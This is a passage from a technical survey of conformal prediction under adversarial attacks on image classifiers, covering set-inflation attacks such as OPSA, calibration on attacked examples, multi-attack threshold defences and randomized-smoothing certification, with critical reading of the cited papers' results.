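Jeary and colleagues prove a stronger version. For each calibration picture, they compute an upper bound on the worst score that any perturbation within the budget could produce, rather than running one attack. No attack within the budget can push a test picture's score above its worst score, and the worst scores of the calibration and test pictures are exchangeable, so coverage holds against every such attack. Calibrating on PGD examples doesn't guarantee coverage against attacks stronger than PGD.

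Coverage of 90% in this set-up doesn't show that the classifier resists the attack, because the sets grow to make up for its errors, as they would with any poor classifier. A few successful attacks are enough to raise the threshold. If the attack pushes the true label's probability below 0.03 on ten of the 99 calibration pictures, the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is above 0.97. Every future picture then gets every label with a probability of at least 0.03, including pictures on which the attack would have failed.

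Liu and colleagues took classifiers that had not been adversarially trained and attacked both the calibration and the test images. They used PGD100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for APS and RAPS, and 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the smoothed method of Gendler and colleagues. The target coverage was 90%.

All three methods kept their coverage, but their sets included nearly every class (10 labels for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100). On clean images, the same classifiers gave sets averaging 1.03 and 2.39 labels. With purely random scores, a set would have to include nine of the ten CIFAR-10 labels to reach 90% coverage, so the classifier contributed almost nothing under this attack.

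Liu and colleagues describe these classifiers as not adversarially trained, but they also state that every experiment started from a ResNet50 adversarially trained on other data with a budget of 4/255. Presumably "standard" refers to the later training on CIFAR. If so, any robustness the network started with did not survive that training well enough to keep the prediction sets small. Liu and colleagues also attribute attacking both the calibration and test images to Gendler and colleagues, who describe using clean calibration data.

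### Reading the two kinds of figure

Coverage fell to 27% under the weaker attack, used by Gendler and colleagues, and survived the stronger one only because Liu and colleagues let the threshold adjust to it. On CIFAR images, a perturbation that uses the stronger attack's full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, 14 times the budget that Gendler and colleagues allowed.

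An attack that removes the true label in one set-up would probably enlarge the set in the other, and vice versa. In the CIFAR-10 test by Gendler and colleagues, the ResNet's top label was right for 26.7% of attacked pictures. To reach 90% coverage after calibration on attacked pictures, the sets would have to contain the true label for at least another 63% of pictures. Each of those sets would need at least two labels, because the true label is not the top one. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested needed nearly the whole list of labels to keep the true one in. With a threshold calibrated on clean data and sets of about one label, they would almost certainly have lost most of their coverage.

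The two kinds of figure therefore can't be used to rank two models or two attacks, even on the same dataset. A report of coverage under attack should give the kind of calibration and the average set size as well as the norm and the budget. A curve of coverage under attack against average set size is better than either number alone. Liu and colleagues plot such curves for their adversarially trained classifiers by varying the threshold. Clean and attacked calibration give different points on a curve, but the curve itself doesn't depend on which images were used to set the threshold.

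## How does an attacker enlarge a prediction set without knowing the threshold?

Suppose a perturbed cat picture gets probabilities of 0.30 for cat, 0.26 for dog, 0.24 for fox and 0.20 for rabbit. Cat is still the top label, but the clean THR threshold of 0.80 admits every label with a probability of at least 0.20, so the prediction set contains all four. Enlarging the set this way would be easiest for an attacker who knew the threshold, but the published inflation attacks don't use it.

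### How many labels can enter?

Under THR, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 1 − q, where q is the threshold. If N labels enter, their probabilities add up to at least N(1 − q), and probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Therefore

N ≤ 1/(1 − q)

At q = 0.80, the set can hold at most five labels, whether the classifier has ten classes or 1,000. If q is below 0.5, the set can't hold more than one label, so the attacker can't enlarge it and can only swap the label or empty the set. An accurate classifier with a modest coverage target may well have a q below 0.5.

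The limit rises quickly as q approaches 1, from 33 labels at q = 0.97 to 100 at q = 0.99. Choosing higher coverage raises the threshold, which makes exclusion harder but lets an inflation attack produce larger sets.

APS has no such cap. It adds up probabilities from the largest down, so if 1,000 classes have nearly equal probabilities and the threshold is 0.90, the set includes about 900 labels. With few classes, APS can still give the smaller set. In the cat picture above, the running totals are 0.30, 0.56, 0.80 and 1.00, so an APS threshold of 0.90 excludes rabbit. RAPS restores a cap by adding a rank penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 for each rank beyond the fifth and a threshold of 1.0, the set can contain at most 14 labels.

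The THR cap depends on the probabilities adding up to 1. Some implementations instead apply the threshold to the logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can lift every label over a fixed logit threshold.

### OPSA: counting labels with a smooth function

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPSA ("optimal size attack"), an attack designed specifically to enlarge prediction sets. The attacker can compute the classifier's gradients but knows neither α nor the threshold. The paper defines its sets on logits, so the cap of 1/(1 − q) doesn't apply to them as written.

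A gradient attack can't maximize the set size directly. The size is a whole number, so a tiny change to the pixels almost always leaves it the same and the gradient is zero. Bao and colleagues therefore replace each label's in-or-out status with a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. For a cut-off τ on the logits, the soft count of labels is

M_T = Σ_k σ((f_k − τ)/T)

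Here f_k is the logit of label k, and T is a positive number called the temperature. A label far above the cut-off adds nearly 1 to the count, and a label far below it adds nearly 0. As T shrinks towards zero, the soft count approaches the actual set size.

Since the attacker doesn't know τ, OPSA uses the true label's own logit in its place, computed on the perturbed picture. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes

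Σ_k σ((f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ))/T)

where y is the true label. The true label always contributes σ(0) = 0.5. Every other label contributes more than half if it outranks the true label and less than half if it doesn't. At a very low temperature, the sum is just the true label's rank minus 0.5.

The attacker does not need to know α, the error rate the operator chose, because THR and APS both add labels in order from most to least probable. A set that contains the true label therefore also contains every label ranked above it. If the true label is "cat" and an attack pushes it down to sixth place, any set that still contains it has at least six labels.

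OPSA doesn't require the threshold, but the attacker has to know or guess the true label. An automated attack could use the classifier's prediction on the clean picture as its guess, but that prediction may be wrong. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bao and colleagues attacked was right on just 48.48% of clean pictures. If the guess is wrong, OPSA pushes down the wrong label and may lift the true one.

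The attack then runs like PGD, but with the soft count in place of the classification loss. Each step follows the gradient of the count, then projects the result so that the perturbation stays within the budget and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. In practice, the gradient step uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts each pixel value's step size to recent gradients. The experiments used ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, OPSA took a little longer than ten steps of PGD, while AutoAttack took roughly 25 to 95 times as long as OPSA, depending on the classifier.

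### What OPSA prefers when the threshold is fixed

When the true label's score stands in for the threshold, the attacker can raise the soft count either by raising the other labels' scores or by lowering the true label's score. But if the real threshold doesn't change, lowering the true label's score may exclude that label without enlarging the set.

The cat picture shows how much the two goals can differ. At T = 1, each label's contribution simplifies to p_k/(p_k + p_y), where p_k is that label's probability and p_y is the true label's. The table uses this formula for four versions of the picture, with a THR threshold of 0.80.

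| Probabilities of cat, dog, fox, rabbit | Prediction set | OPSA's soft count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | {cat} | 0.87 |
| 0.30, 0.26, 0.24, 0.20 | All four labels | 1.81 |
| 0.15, 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 | {dog} | 2.20 |
| 0.05, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 | {dog, fox, rabbit} | 3.08 |

OPSA would choose the third picture, whose set contains only one label, a wrong one, over the second, whose set contains every label. OPSA is therefore partly an exclusion attack when the threshold is fixed.

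The same thing happens in Bao and colleagues' worked example, which has four labels and a single input number that the attacker may move from 2 to 2.5. Label 1 is the true label. The move changes the logits from 3, 5, 3 and 0.6 to 2.5, 5.5, 3.25 and 0.5, and raises the soft count at T = 1 from 1.96 to 2.25. The paper describes the set as growing from {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3}, but labels 1 and 3 start with equal logits, so no cut-off could have admitted only one of them. With the cut-off fixed at 3, the set shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3}, losing the true label.

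An attacker who has estimated the threshold, for instance from the sets the system returns, could avoid the problem by using that estimate in the soft count in place of f_y. The attack would then target the actual set size and wouldn't need the true label. Bao and colleagues didn't test this version.

The temperature T had little effect above T = 1 on a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with OPSA-AT, the defence that accompanies the attack. Sets averaged 22.06 labels at T = 0.001, 29.35 at T = 0.1, 33.30 at T = 1, and 33.50 from T = 10 to T = 1,000. The attack was weakest at the lowest temperature, where its objective most resembles a count, at least on this classifier. At a very low temperature, only labels almost tied with the true one produce a useful gradient. At T = 1,000, the sigmoid is practically a straight line over any realistic range of logits, so the attack just raises the average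 logit relative to the true label's.

### Maximizing entropy instead

Liu and colleagues tried a more direct way to make a classifier uncertain. Their attack maximizes the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels share it equally. The attacker needs neither the threshold nor the true label. Apart from this objective, the attack is ordinary PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255.

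An attacker can enlarge the prediction set under APS, the score used in these tests, by making all labels equally probable, because the set then includes nearly every label. Under THR with a fixed threshold, the same attack can empty the set. At q = 0.80, a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to be included, but an even spread over ten classes gives each only 0.10. The attacker would get the largest THR set by spreading the probability evenly over five labels and leaving none for the other five.

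Even under APS, the entropy attack did no better than PGD. On CIFAR-100, a classifier with standard adversarial training gave sets of 23.82 labels under the entropy attack and 23.79 under PGD100, compared with 6.19 on clean images. The standard deviation over 15 trials was almost one label, so there is no measurable difference between the two attacks. For a classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the sizes were 27.67 and 27.60.

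PGD and the entropy attack may enlarge prediction sets in different ways. Liu and colleagues perturbed the calibration pictures as well as the test pictures, so any attack that lowers the probabilities of the true labels raises the threshold and enlarges every set. PGD lowers those probabilities, while the entropy attack spreads each picture's probability more evenly across the labels.

### How much larger are the sets under OPSA?

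Bao and colleagues compared OPSA with seven other attacks on several adversarially trained classifiers, with a target coverage of 90%. In the table, "FGSM" means adversarial training with a one-step version of PGD, and MART and BETA-AT are other variants of adversarial training. The PGD columns show the larger of the results for 10 and 40 steps.

| Classifier's training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, OPSA | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, OPSA |
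|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.07 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 64.95 | 32.00 | 65.56 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 38.22 | 33.06 | 39.23 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 | 32.05 | 13.70 | 32.30 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 | 35.17 | 13.58 | 35.38 |
| BETA-AT | 7.06 | 6.84 | 7.71 | 7.34 | 71.12 | 75.10 | 75.25 |

OPSA gives the largest sets in every row except BETA-AT on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack reaches 7.71 labels. But its lead over PGD is tiny, at 0.03 to 0.22 labels (1% to 4%) in the first four CIFAR-10 rows.

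Even that may overstate the difference. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the biggest gaps in set size, FGSM and MART, also had the biggest gaps in coverage, and larger sets cover more. Coverage was 89.61% under OPSA and 88.33% under PGD for the FGSM-trained classifier, and 90.46% and 89.04% for MART. Going from 7.07 labels to all ten would raise the FGSM-trained classifier's coverage from 88.33% to 100%, an average of a quarter of a label per percentage point. At that rate, the 1.28-point gap in coverage could account for the whole 0.22-label gap in set size.

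The error bars don't settle the question, because they apparently leave out variation between calibration sets and between training runs. The paper gives ±0.02 labels for most of the CIFAR-10 set sizes and about ±0.35 points for coverage, and a sample of 8,000 test images would produce that coverage error by itself.

The two attacks probably give such similar results because they work on the same quantities. PGD's usual loss can be written as log Σ_k exp(f_k − f_y), which uses the same differences between logits as OPSA. One wrong label can raise PGD's loss without limit if its logit is far enough above the true label's, whereas OPSA counts each label for at most 1 and so favors raising many. Both objectives still increase when the true label's logit falls. For the TRADES-trained classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped from 77.84% on clean images to 51.58% under OPSA and 50.75% under 40-step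 PGD. OPSA therefore differs from the attack in the opening example, which leaves the top label correct.

Some of the classifiers in these tests produced large prediction sets even without an attack. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the PGD-trained classifier's sets averaged 4.15 of the ten labels, which left an attacker little room to make them worse. BETA-AT's sets averaged 7.06 labels on clean pictures but only 3.20 under the one-step attack. Perturbations computed from the true label can contain information about it, and BETA-AT may have learned to use that information.

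On mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, OPSA again produced slightly larger prediction sets than PGD for the classifiers trained with FGSM, TRADES and MART. But the PGD-trained classifier's sets averaged 56.63 labels on clean pictures and 40.00 under OPSA. It classified only 4.71% of clean pictures correctly. Bao and colleagues used a part of the dataset with 64 classes, where guessing would need 57.6 labels for 90% coverage, so this classifier did hardly better than guessing.

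### What would happen with clean calibration?

Bao and colleagues perturbed both the calibration and the test pictures, so the sizes in the table partly reflect a higher threshold.

A deployed system would more likely use a threshold set on clean data. The MART-trained classifier returned an average of 1.29 labels on clean CIFAR-10 images and 5.40 under OPSA. With the clean threshold, the prediction sets would exclude many of those extra labels, along with many of the true ones. OPSA cut this classifier's accuracy from 81.69% to 35.09%, so coverage would probably fall sharply and set size would increase less. The paper gives no figures for that case.

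The entropy results of Liu and colleagues have the same limitation. To show that an outsider can enlarge the sets of a cleanly calibrated system, an experiment would have to attack only the test pictures. The most informative experiment would use the soft count with an estimated threshold, and for THR the result could be compared with the cap of 1/(1 − q).

### Why does AutoAttack give smaller sets?

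AutoAttack causes more misclassifications than plain PGD but often produces much smaller prediction sets. For the CIFAR-100 classifier with standard adversarial training, Liu and colleagues measured 24.89% accuracy and an average set size of 14.29 under AutoAttack, compared with 28.49% and 23.79 under PGD100. Coverage was a little higher under AutoAttack (91.99% against 90.45%), so the gap in set size would be wider at equal coverage. They remark that a stronger attack can lead to smaller sets.

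A likely explanation is that AutoAttack stops as soon as the top label is wrong, which would leave the true label with only a slightly lower score. Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) describes AutoAttack's four components, which run in a fixed order. Once one component makes the classifier mislabel a picture, the later components don't run on that picture.

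But AutoAttack's first component, a version of PGD called APGD, doesn't stop early. In torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, APGD completes all its steps and keeps the latest misclassified picture it has found, so the true label's probability can keep falling after the first error. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifiers tested by Croce and Hein, APGD accounted for about 85% and 95% of the pictures that AutoAttack caused them to misclassify.

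The later components enlarge prediction sets less. One of them, FAB, searches for the smallest change, so it leaves the true label almost tied for first place. Another uses a loss that compares the true label with a single chosen rival. Neither objective gives much reward for pushing the true label far down the list, but these components attack too few images to explain a gap of nearly ten labels.

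A better explanation is that AutoAttack leaves many pictures unperturbed, whereas PGD100 perturbs them all. AutoAttack skips pictures that the classifier already gets wrong, and it returns the original when every component attack fails. These rules change the prediction sets but not the accuracy. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 31.08% of clean pictures wrong, and the attack failed on another 24.89%. If Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack's default output, about 56% of their "attacked" pictures were clean.

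Pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack matter most, because with a 90% target the threshold depends on the tenth of calibration pictures with the worst scores, and many of those are already misclassified. PGD makes their scores even worse, while AutoAttack doesn't change these pictures. The gap between the two attacks should therefore be largest where clean accuracy is lowest. Liu and colleagues' results for standard adversarial training roughly follow that pattern, although Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and CIFAR-100 are in the reverse of the predicted order.

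| Dataset | Wrong without an attack | Set size, PGD100 | Set size, AutoAttack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 3.10 | 2.54 | 18% |
| Caltech-256 | 25% | 43.20 | 23.73 | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31% | 23.79 | 14.29 | 40% |
| CUB-200 | 35% | 37.37 | 17.75 | 53% |

The PGD-trained classifiers of Bao and colleagues are a clearer test. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 48.48% to 41.58%, so it should have altered only about 7% of the pictures. The average set size was 4.16 under attack and 4.15 on clean pictures, and coverage was 89.40% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, with about 5% of the pictures altered, the average size was 33.06 under attack and 32.93 on clean pictures, and coverage was again identical. PGD, which alters every picture, raised the CIFAR-100 average to 38.22.

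The APGD code in torchattacks has an option that attacks every picture, including those already misclassified, and keeps the version of each with the highest loss. Using it would make APGD's set sizes comparable with those from PGD and OPSA.

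## Does calibrating on attacked examples restore the guarantee?

An operator can also use calibration as a defence by picking a likely attack and setting the threshold on images perturbed by it. The classifier stays the same and new images need no extra computation, but the prediction sets grow for all images, including unattacked ones. Whether this protects against an actual attack depends on how closely that attack resembles the assumed one.

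### When coverage carries over

Let A be the assumed attack and B the real one. Let S_A and S_B be the true label's scores on a test picture after each attack, and q_A the threshold calibrated with A.

If the attacker also uses A, the rank argument applies to the attacked scores, so P(S_A ≤ q_A) ≥ 1 − α. Now suppose B never raises a true label's score further than A does, so that S_B ≤ S_A on every picture. Whenever S_A is at or below the threshold, S_B is too, and therefore

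P(S_B ≤ q_A) ≥ P(S_A ≤ q_A) ≥ 1 − α

The operator doesn't need to know B for this, only that A does at least as much damage everywhere. Real attacks rarely satisfy such a strict condition. For any two attacks,

coverage under B = coverage under A − P(S_A ≤ q_A < S_B) + P(S_B ≤ q_A < S_A)

The first probability on the right is that of only B removing the true label from a picture's prediction set, and the second is that of only A doing so. Coverage falls when the first is larger.

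In the earlier cat example, the attacked threshold of 0.97 keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.03. If the assumed attack lowers cat's probability to 0.04, cat stays in the set. If the attacker runs PGD for longer with the same perturbation budget and lowers it to 0.02, cat drops out. A different loss or a better starting point could have the same effect.

### How far off can the budget be?

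In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Xunlei Qian and Yue Xing studied what happens when the calibration and test attacks differ only in budget.

For small budgets, a first-order calculation gives the answer. Look at pictures whose true label scores right at the clean threshold. Let c be the average rate at which the attack raises their scores per unit of budget, and let g be the density of clean scores at that point. Calibrating with budget ε_cal raises the threshold by about c·ε_cal, while the test attack raises the scores near it by about c·ε_test. So

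coverage ≈ 1 − α − g·c·(ε_test − ε_cal)

Coverage is on target when the budgets match, and a larger calibration budget raises it. Qian and Xing prove a version of this with extra terms for sampling error, assuming that probabilities change smoothly with the input. (Their printed formula makes the slope about twice as steep, apparently through a slip in the algebra.)

If the operator tolerates a deviation of β, coverage is acceptable as long as ε_test is within β/(g·c) of ε_cal. A stronger calibration attack shifts this range towards larger budgets but doesn't widen it.

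Their experiments used the THR score, a 90% coverage target, and two architectures, ResNet-50d and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits). Every attack was FGSM, the one-step version of PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget. They calibrated at a budget of 8/255 and tested from 2/255 to 14/255, then calibrated at 16/255 and tested from 10/255 to 22/255. They counted coverage between 88% and 92% as acceptable.

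The theory fits well for the vision transformer with light adversarial training, at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, coverage fell by about 0.6 points for each 1/255 added to the test attack budget. Coverage stayed within the band for a window of test budgets, which ran from 6/255 to 11/255 after calibration at 8/255 and from 14/255 to 20/255 after calibration at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, the windows were 6/255 to 10/255 and 14/255 to 18/255. These figures mostly show the window moving with the calibration budget, as the theorem predicts, although the paper's text describes it as widening.

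At 0.6 points per step, coverage on clean pictures and on pictures attacked at 8/255 would differ by about five points. The band is only four points wide, which allows a window of five or six steps, so no single calibration budget would keep this classifier's coverage inside the band for both.

### A weaker attack can break coverage too

Calibrating for a stronger attack than the real one can be unsafe, as the CIFAR-10 results for the vision transformer show, even though the formula suggests it is only wasteful. All rows below use calibration at 8/255.

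| Adversarial training budget | Coverage, test 2/255 | Coverage, test 8/255 | Coverage, test 14/255 | Set size, test 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The pattern reverses in the last two rows. The classifier trained at 12/255 has the smallest sets of the five, but under the weakest attack they omit the true label almost 30% of the time.

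A likely cause is that the network has learned to infer the true label from the perturbation, as suggested earlier for BETA-AT. It then classifies attacked pictures more easily than nearly clean ones, so calibrating on attacked pictures gives a threshold that is too low for other pictures. If this trend holds, coverage on unperturbed pictures would be below 70%, and honest users would get the sets least likely to contain the true label.

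The reversal also undermines the paper's claim that a stronger calibration attack never lowers coverage. For the classifier trained at 12/255 and tested at 10/255, raising the calibration budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut coverage from 91.2% to 88.8%.

None of this tests a different kind of attack from the one used for calibration. Qian and Xing argue that the guarantee doesn't depend on the attack or norm, which is true if the same procedure perturbs the calibration and test examples. A threshold calibrated with FGSM has no guarantee against PGD at the same budget, and a network that has learned to exploit FGSM's perturbations could do much worse against PGD.

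On TinyImageNet, coverage was close to 90% when the calibration and test attacks had the same budget, but the sets were too large to be useful. With both attacks at 8/255, the classifiers trained at budgets up to 12/255 returned between 136 and 178 of the 200 labels, while random scores would need about 180 to reach 90% coverage. Adversarial training didn't reliably shrink the sets, since the classifier trained at 8/255 returned 178 labels and the one with no adversarial training returned 160.

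### Taking the largest threshold over a list

An operator can guard against weak and strong attacks together by calibrating at several attack budgets, including zero, and keeping the largest threshold. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to different kinds of attack, using clean images and images attacked with FGSM, PGD, SPSA and CW. SPSA estimates the gradient by querying the model at randomly shifted inputs, so it doesn't need the model's weights. CW searches for a small change that causes a misclassification.

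One method computes a threshold for each attack on a list and uses the largest. Raising the threshold never removes a label, so the final set contains the set that each attack's threshold would give. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α under every attack on the list.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove a more general result for data from several sources, such as hospitals, when the source of a new example is unknown. They compute a p-value for each label under each source and keep the label if the p-value is high enough for at least one source, so the final set is the union of the sources' sets. Coverage then holds for each source and for any mixture of them. If all sources share one score, the union is the set given by the largest threshold. So an attacker gains nothing by drawing attacks from the list at random.

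An attacker who chooses an attack separately for each picture can still lower coverage. Suppose that, at the largest threshold, PGD removes the true label from the prediction sets of one tenth of pictures, and SPSA removes it for a different tenth. Each attack leaves coverage at 90%, and so does a random mixture of the two. But if the attacker tries both on every picture and submits whichever works, coverage falls to 80%. With m attacks on the list, the miss rate could in principle reach mα.

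The operator can close this gap by running every listed attack on each calibration picture, keeping the picture's highest score, and taking the quantile of those scores. Using the worst attack on the list for each picture is a single procedure, so the proof at the start of this section covers any choice the attacker makes from the list. This needs no more attack runs than before, but the threshold stays the same or rises, so the sets may grow.

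### Choosing a classifier as a game

Using the largest threshold protects coverage but doesn't determine which classifier to use. Luo and colleagues trained one ResNet18 network on clean images and others on images from one attack each. They treat the choice of classifier as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks an attack from the list. Each classifier uses its own largest threshold, and the attacker's gain is the average set size. Either side may randomize. The defender estimates the set sizes on a separate batch of data and solves for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone.

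The experiments used small medical images from three collections: colon tissue (PathMNIST), abdominal CT scans (OrganAMNIST) and kidney cells (TissueMNIST). The table gives average set sizes for OrganAMNIST, which has 11 classes, with the APS score and a 90% coverage target.

| Classifier trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 5.01 | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 |
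| FGSM | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| PGD | 1.24 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| SPSA | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

Luo and colleagues found that the defender's best strategy is often to use a single robust classifier, which beats picking one uniformly at random. The figures in the table show why, although they come from the final test images and leave out two combined classifiers that were also in the game. Against the FGSM-trained classifier, the attacker does best with PGD, which produces sets averaging 1.47 labels. No other classifier in the table has smaller sets against PGD. Neither side gains by switching, so the defender has no reason to mix classifiers. If the defender instead picked uniformly from the four classifiers, the attacker could force an average of 3.52 labels by using FGSM. On PathMNIST, the defender would choose the SPSA-trained classifier for the same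 reason, with an average of 2.90 labels.

Training on any one attack gave nearly the same resistance to the others, so mixing the classifiers could add little robustness. Mixing would help if each classifier had a weakness that another lacked.

The payoff fits an attacker who wants to inflate the prediction sets, but it does not account for one who wants small, wrong sets. Only the coverage requirement addresses the second kind of attacker, and it limits how often sets omit the true label but not how misleading the remaining sets are.

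### What if the attack isn't on the list?

The effect of leaving an attack off the list depends on the classifier. For the OrganAMNIST network trained on clean images, coverage with the largest threshold was 90.0% under PGD and at least 97% in every other case. PGD alone set the threshold, so coverage under PGD would have fallen below the target if the operator had left it out. For the FGSM-trained classifier, coverage was between 90.1% and 91.5% in all five cases, so leaving out any single attack would have made little difference.

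That is encouraging, but in the game Luo and colleagues define, the attacker computes every perturbation on the undefended network, whichever classifier the defender deploys. The listed attacks don't include one that takes gradients from the deployed classifier, which would be more dangerous. New attacks also keep appearing. OPSA came out in 2025, from a team that included all four people who wrote the game-theoretic paper.

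On PathMNIST, with Gendler and colleagues' smoothed score and the undefended network, coverage under PGD was 56.3%, although PGD was a listed attack and the proof guarantees at least 90%. The sets averaged 4.08 labels, compared with 6.28 when the researchers calibrated the same network on PGD alone. The rule uses the largest of the listed attacks' thresholds, so its sets should be at least as large as those calibrated on PGD alone. This run apparently didn't apply the rule as written. An operator should measure coverage under each listed attack on fresh data and not rely on the proof alone.

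### Covering most perturbations instead of a list

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, avoid naming attacks by drawing perturbations at random. Full protection, which they call adversarially robust coverage, means that coverage against the ideal attacker is at least 1 − α. Probabilistically robust coverage requires only

P( y is in C(x + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α

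where C(x + δ) is the prediction set for the perturbed picture and δ is random, drawn independently of the picture.

Their algorithm, aPRCP, takes a quantile of quantiles. The operator chooses a number s between 0 and α, and then:

1. For each calibration example, draw m random perturbations and compute the true label's score under each.
2. Take the quantile of these m scores at level (1 − α)/(1 − α + s). This is the example's robust score.
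3. Set the threshold at the quantile of the n robust scores at level 1 − α + s.

The two levels multiply to 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the inner level is about 94.7% and the outer level is 95%. If m = 100 and n = 99, each robust score is the 96th smallest of 100, and the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 robust scores. Roughly 95% of pictures then keep their true label in the prediction set under about 95% of perturbations. A smaller s requires protection against more of the perturbations around each picture, but for fewer pictures.

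To guarantee only average coverage, an operator could add one random perturbation to each calibration picture and calibrate as usual, because the perturbed examples are still exchangeable with a test picture perturbed the same way. The second quantile also controls how the misses are spread across pictures. Without it, the prediction sets for a small group of pictures could omit the true label under nearly every perturbation.

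Neither version stops an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation. Suppose that, for every picture, one perturbation in a thousand removes the true label from the prediction set. Probabilistically robust coverage is then 99.9%, while adversarially robust coverage is zero. This gap is realistic because harmful directions are rare when there are many pixels. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a random perturbation's component along any given direction is typically only about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of its length. To a first approximation, random noise moves the score about a fiftieth as far as a gradient attack with the same ℓ2 budget. Setting s to zero formally requires protection against every perturbation, but an operator who draws 100 of them sees only the worst of those 100.

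Ghosh and colleagues tested aPRCP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet, ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target on adversarial examples. The method of Gendler and colleagues, which guards against every perturbation within the budget, covered far more than the target and returned large sets. aPRCP came closer to the target with smaller sets on clean, noisy and adversarial images, although the adversarial tests used a separate variant designed for worst-case data. Its sets are smaller partly because its guarantee is weaker. Random noise is a fair model of a dusty lens or a poor sensor, but withstanding an attacker who can search the whole budget requires an upper bound on the worst score, which no number of sampled perturbations can supply.

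## How do certified prediction sets work, and what do they cost?

If no perturbation within the budget can raise a label's score by more than M, an operator can keep coverage at 90% by adding M to the threshold. The resulting sets are called certified because their coverage is proven for every perturbation within the budget, including those from attacks not yet invented. The higher threshold makes sets larger for clean inputs as well as attacked ones, and how much larger depends mostly on how tight a bound M the operator can compute.

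### The threshold correction

Let x be a clean picture, y its true label and q the threshold from clean calibration. If y is in the clean picture's ordinary set, then s(x, y) ≤ q. For every δ within the budget,

s(x + δ, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M ≤ q + M

so y is also in the attacked picture's set at the threshold q + M. The clean set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, and therefore the attacked set does too. The attacker may know the model, the threshold and the defence, and may choose a different attack for each picture.

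If the bound differs from picture to picture, the operator can replace each label's score at test time with the lowest score it could have on any picture within ε of the one received. The clean picture is among those, so the true label's replacement score is no higher than its clean score, and the clean threshold q still works. Alternatively, the operator can calibrate on worst-case scores, as in the proof by Jeary and colleagues described earlier. This usually takes less computation, because it needs a bound only for the true label of each calibration picture, while the test-time version needs one for every label of every new picture. If a single M holds for all pictures, the two versions give the same sets.

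Ordinary networks have no useful bound M on how much an attack can change the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can push a true label's score from near 0 to near 1 with an imperceptible change to the input, and correcting for a shift that large would put every label in the prediction set. A certified method therefore has to change the score, analyse the network or restrict it.

### Smoothing the score

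Randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), the method that Gendler and colleagues proposed, changes the score. It takes a base score S with values between 0 and 1, such as THR, and averages it over noisy copies of the picture:

S_RS(x, y) = E[ S(x + η, y) ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here η adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. RSCP then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ, which converts a number between 0 and 1 into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.80 becomes 0.84. The transformed score can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, a limit called its Lipschitz constant, so M = ε/σ. On the original scale, the corrected threshold is

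q′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ )

The limit of 1/σ comes from the base score whose average can rise most from a given starting value when the picture moves by ε. That score is 0 on one side of a flat boundary in pixel space and 1 on the other, so its average is the share of the noise that lands on the side where it is 1. Moving the picture by ε straight towards that side shifts the noise by ε/σ standard deviations, which is the shift in the formula.

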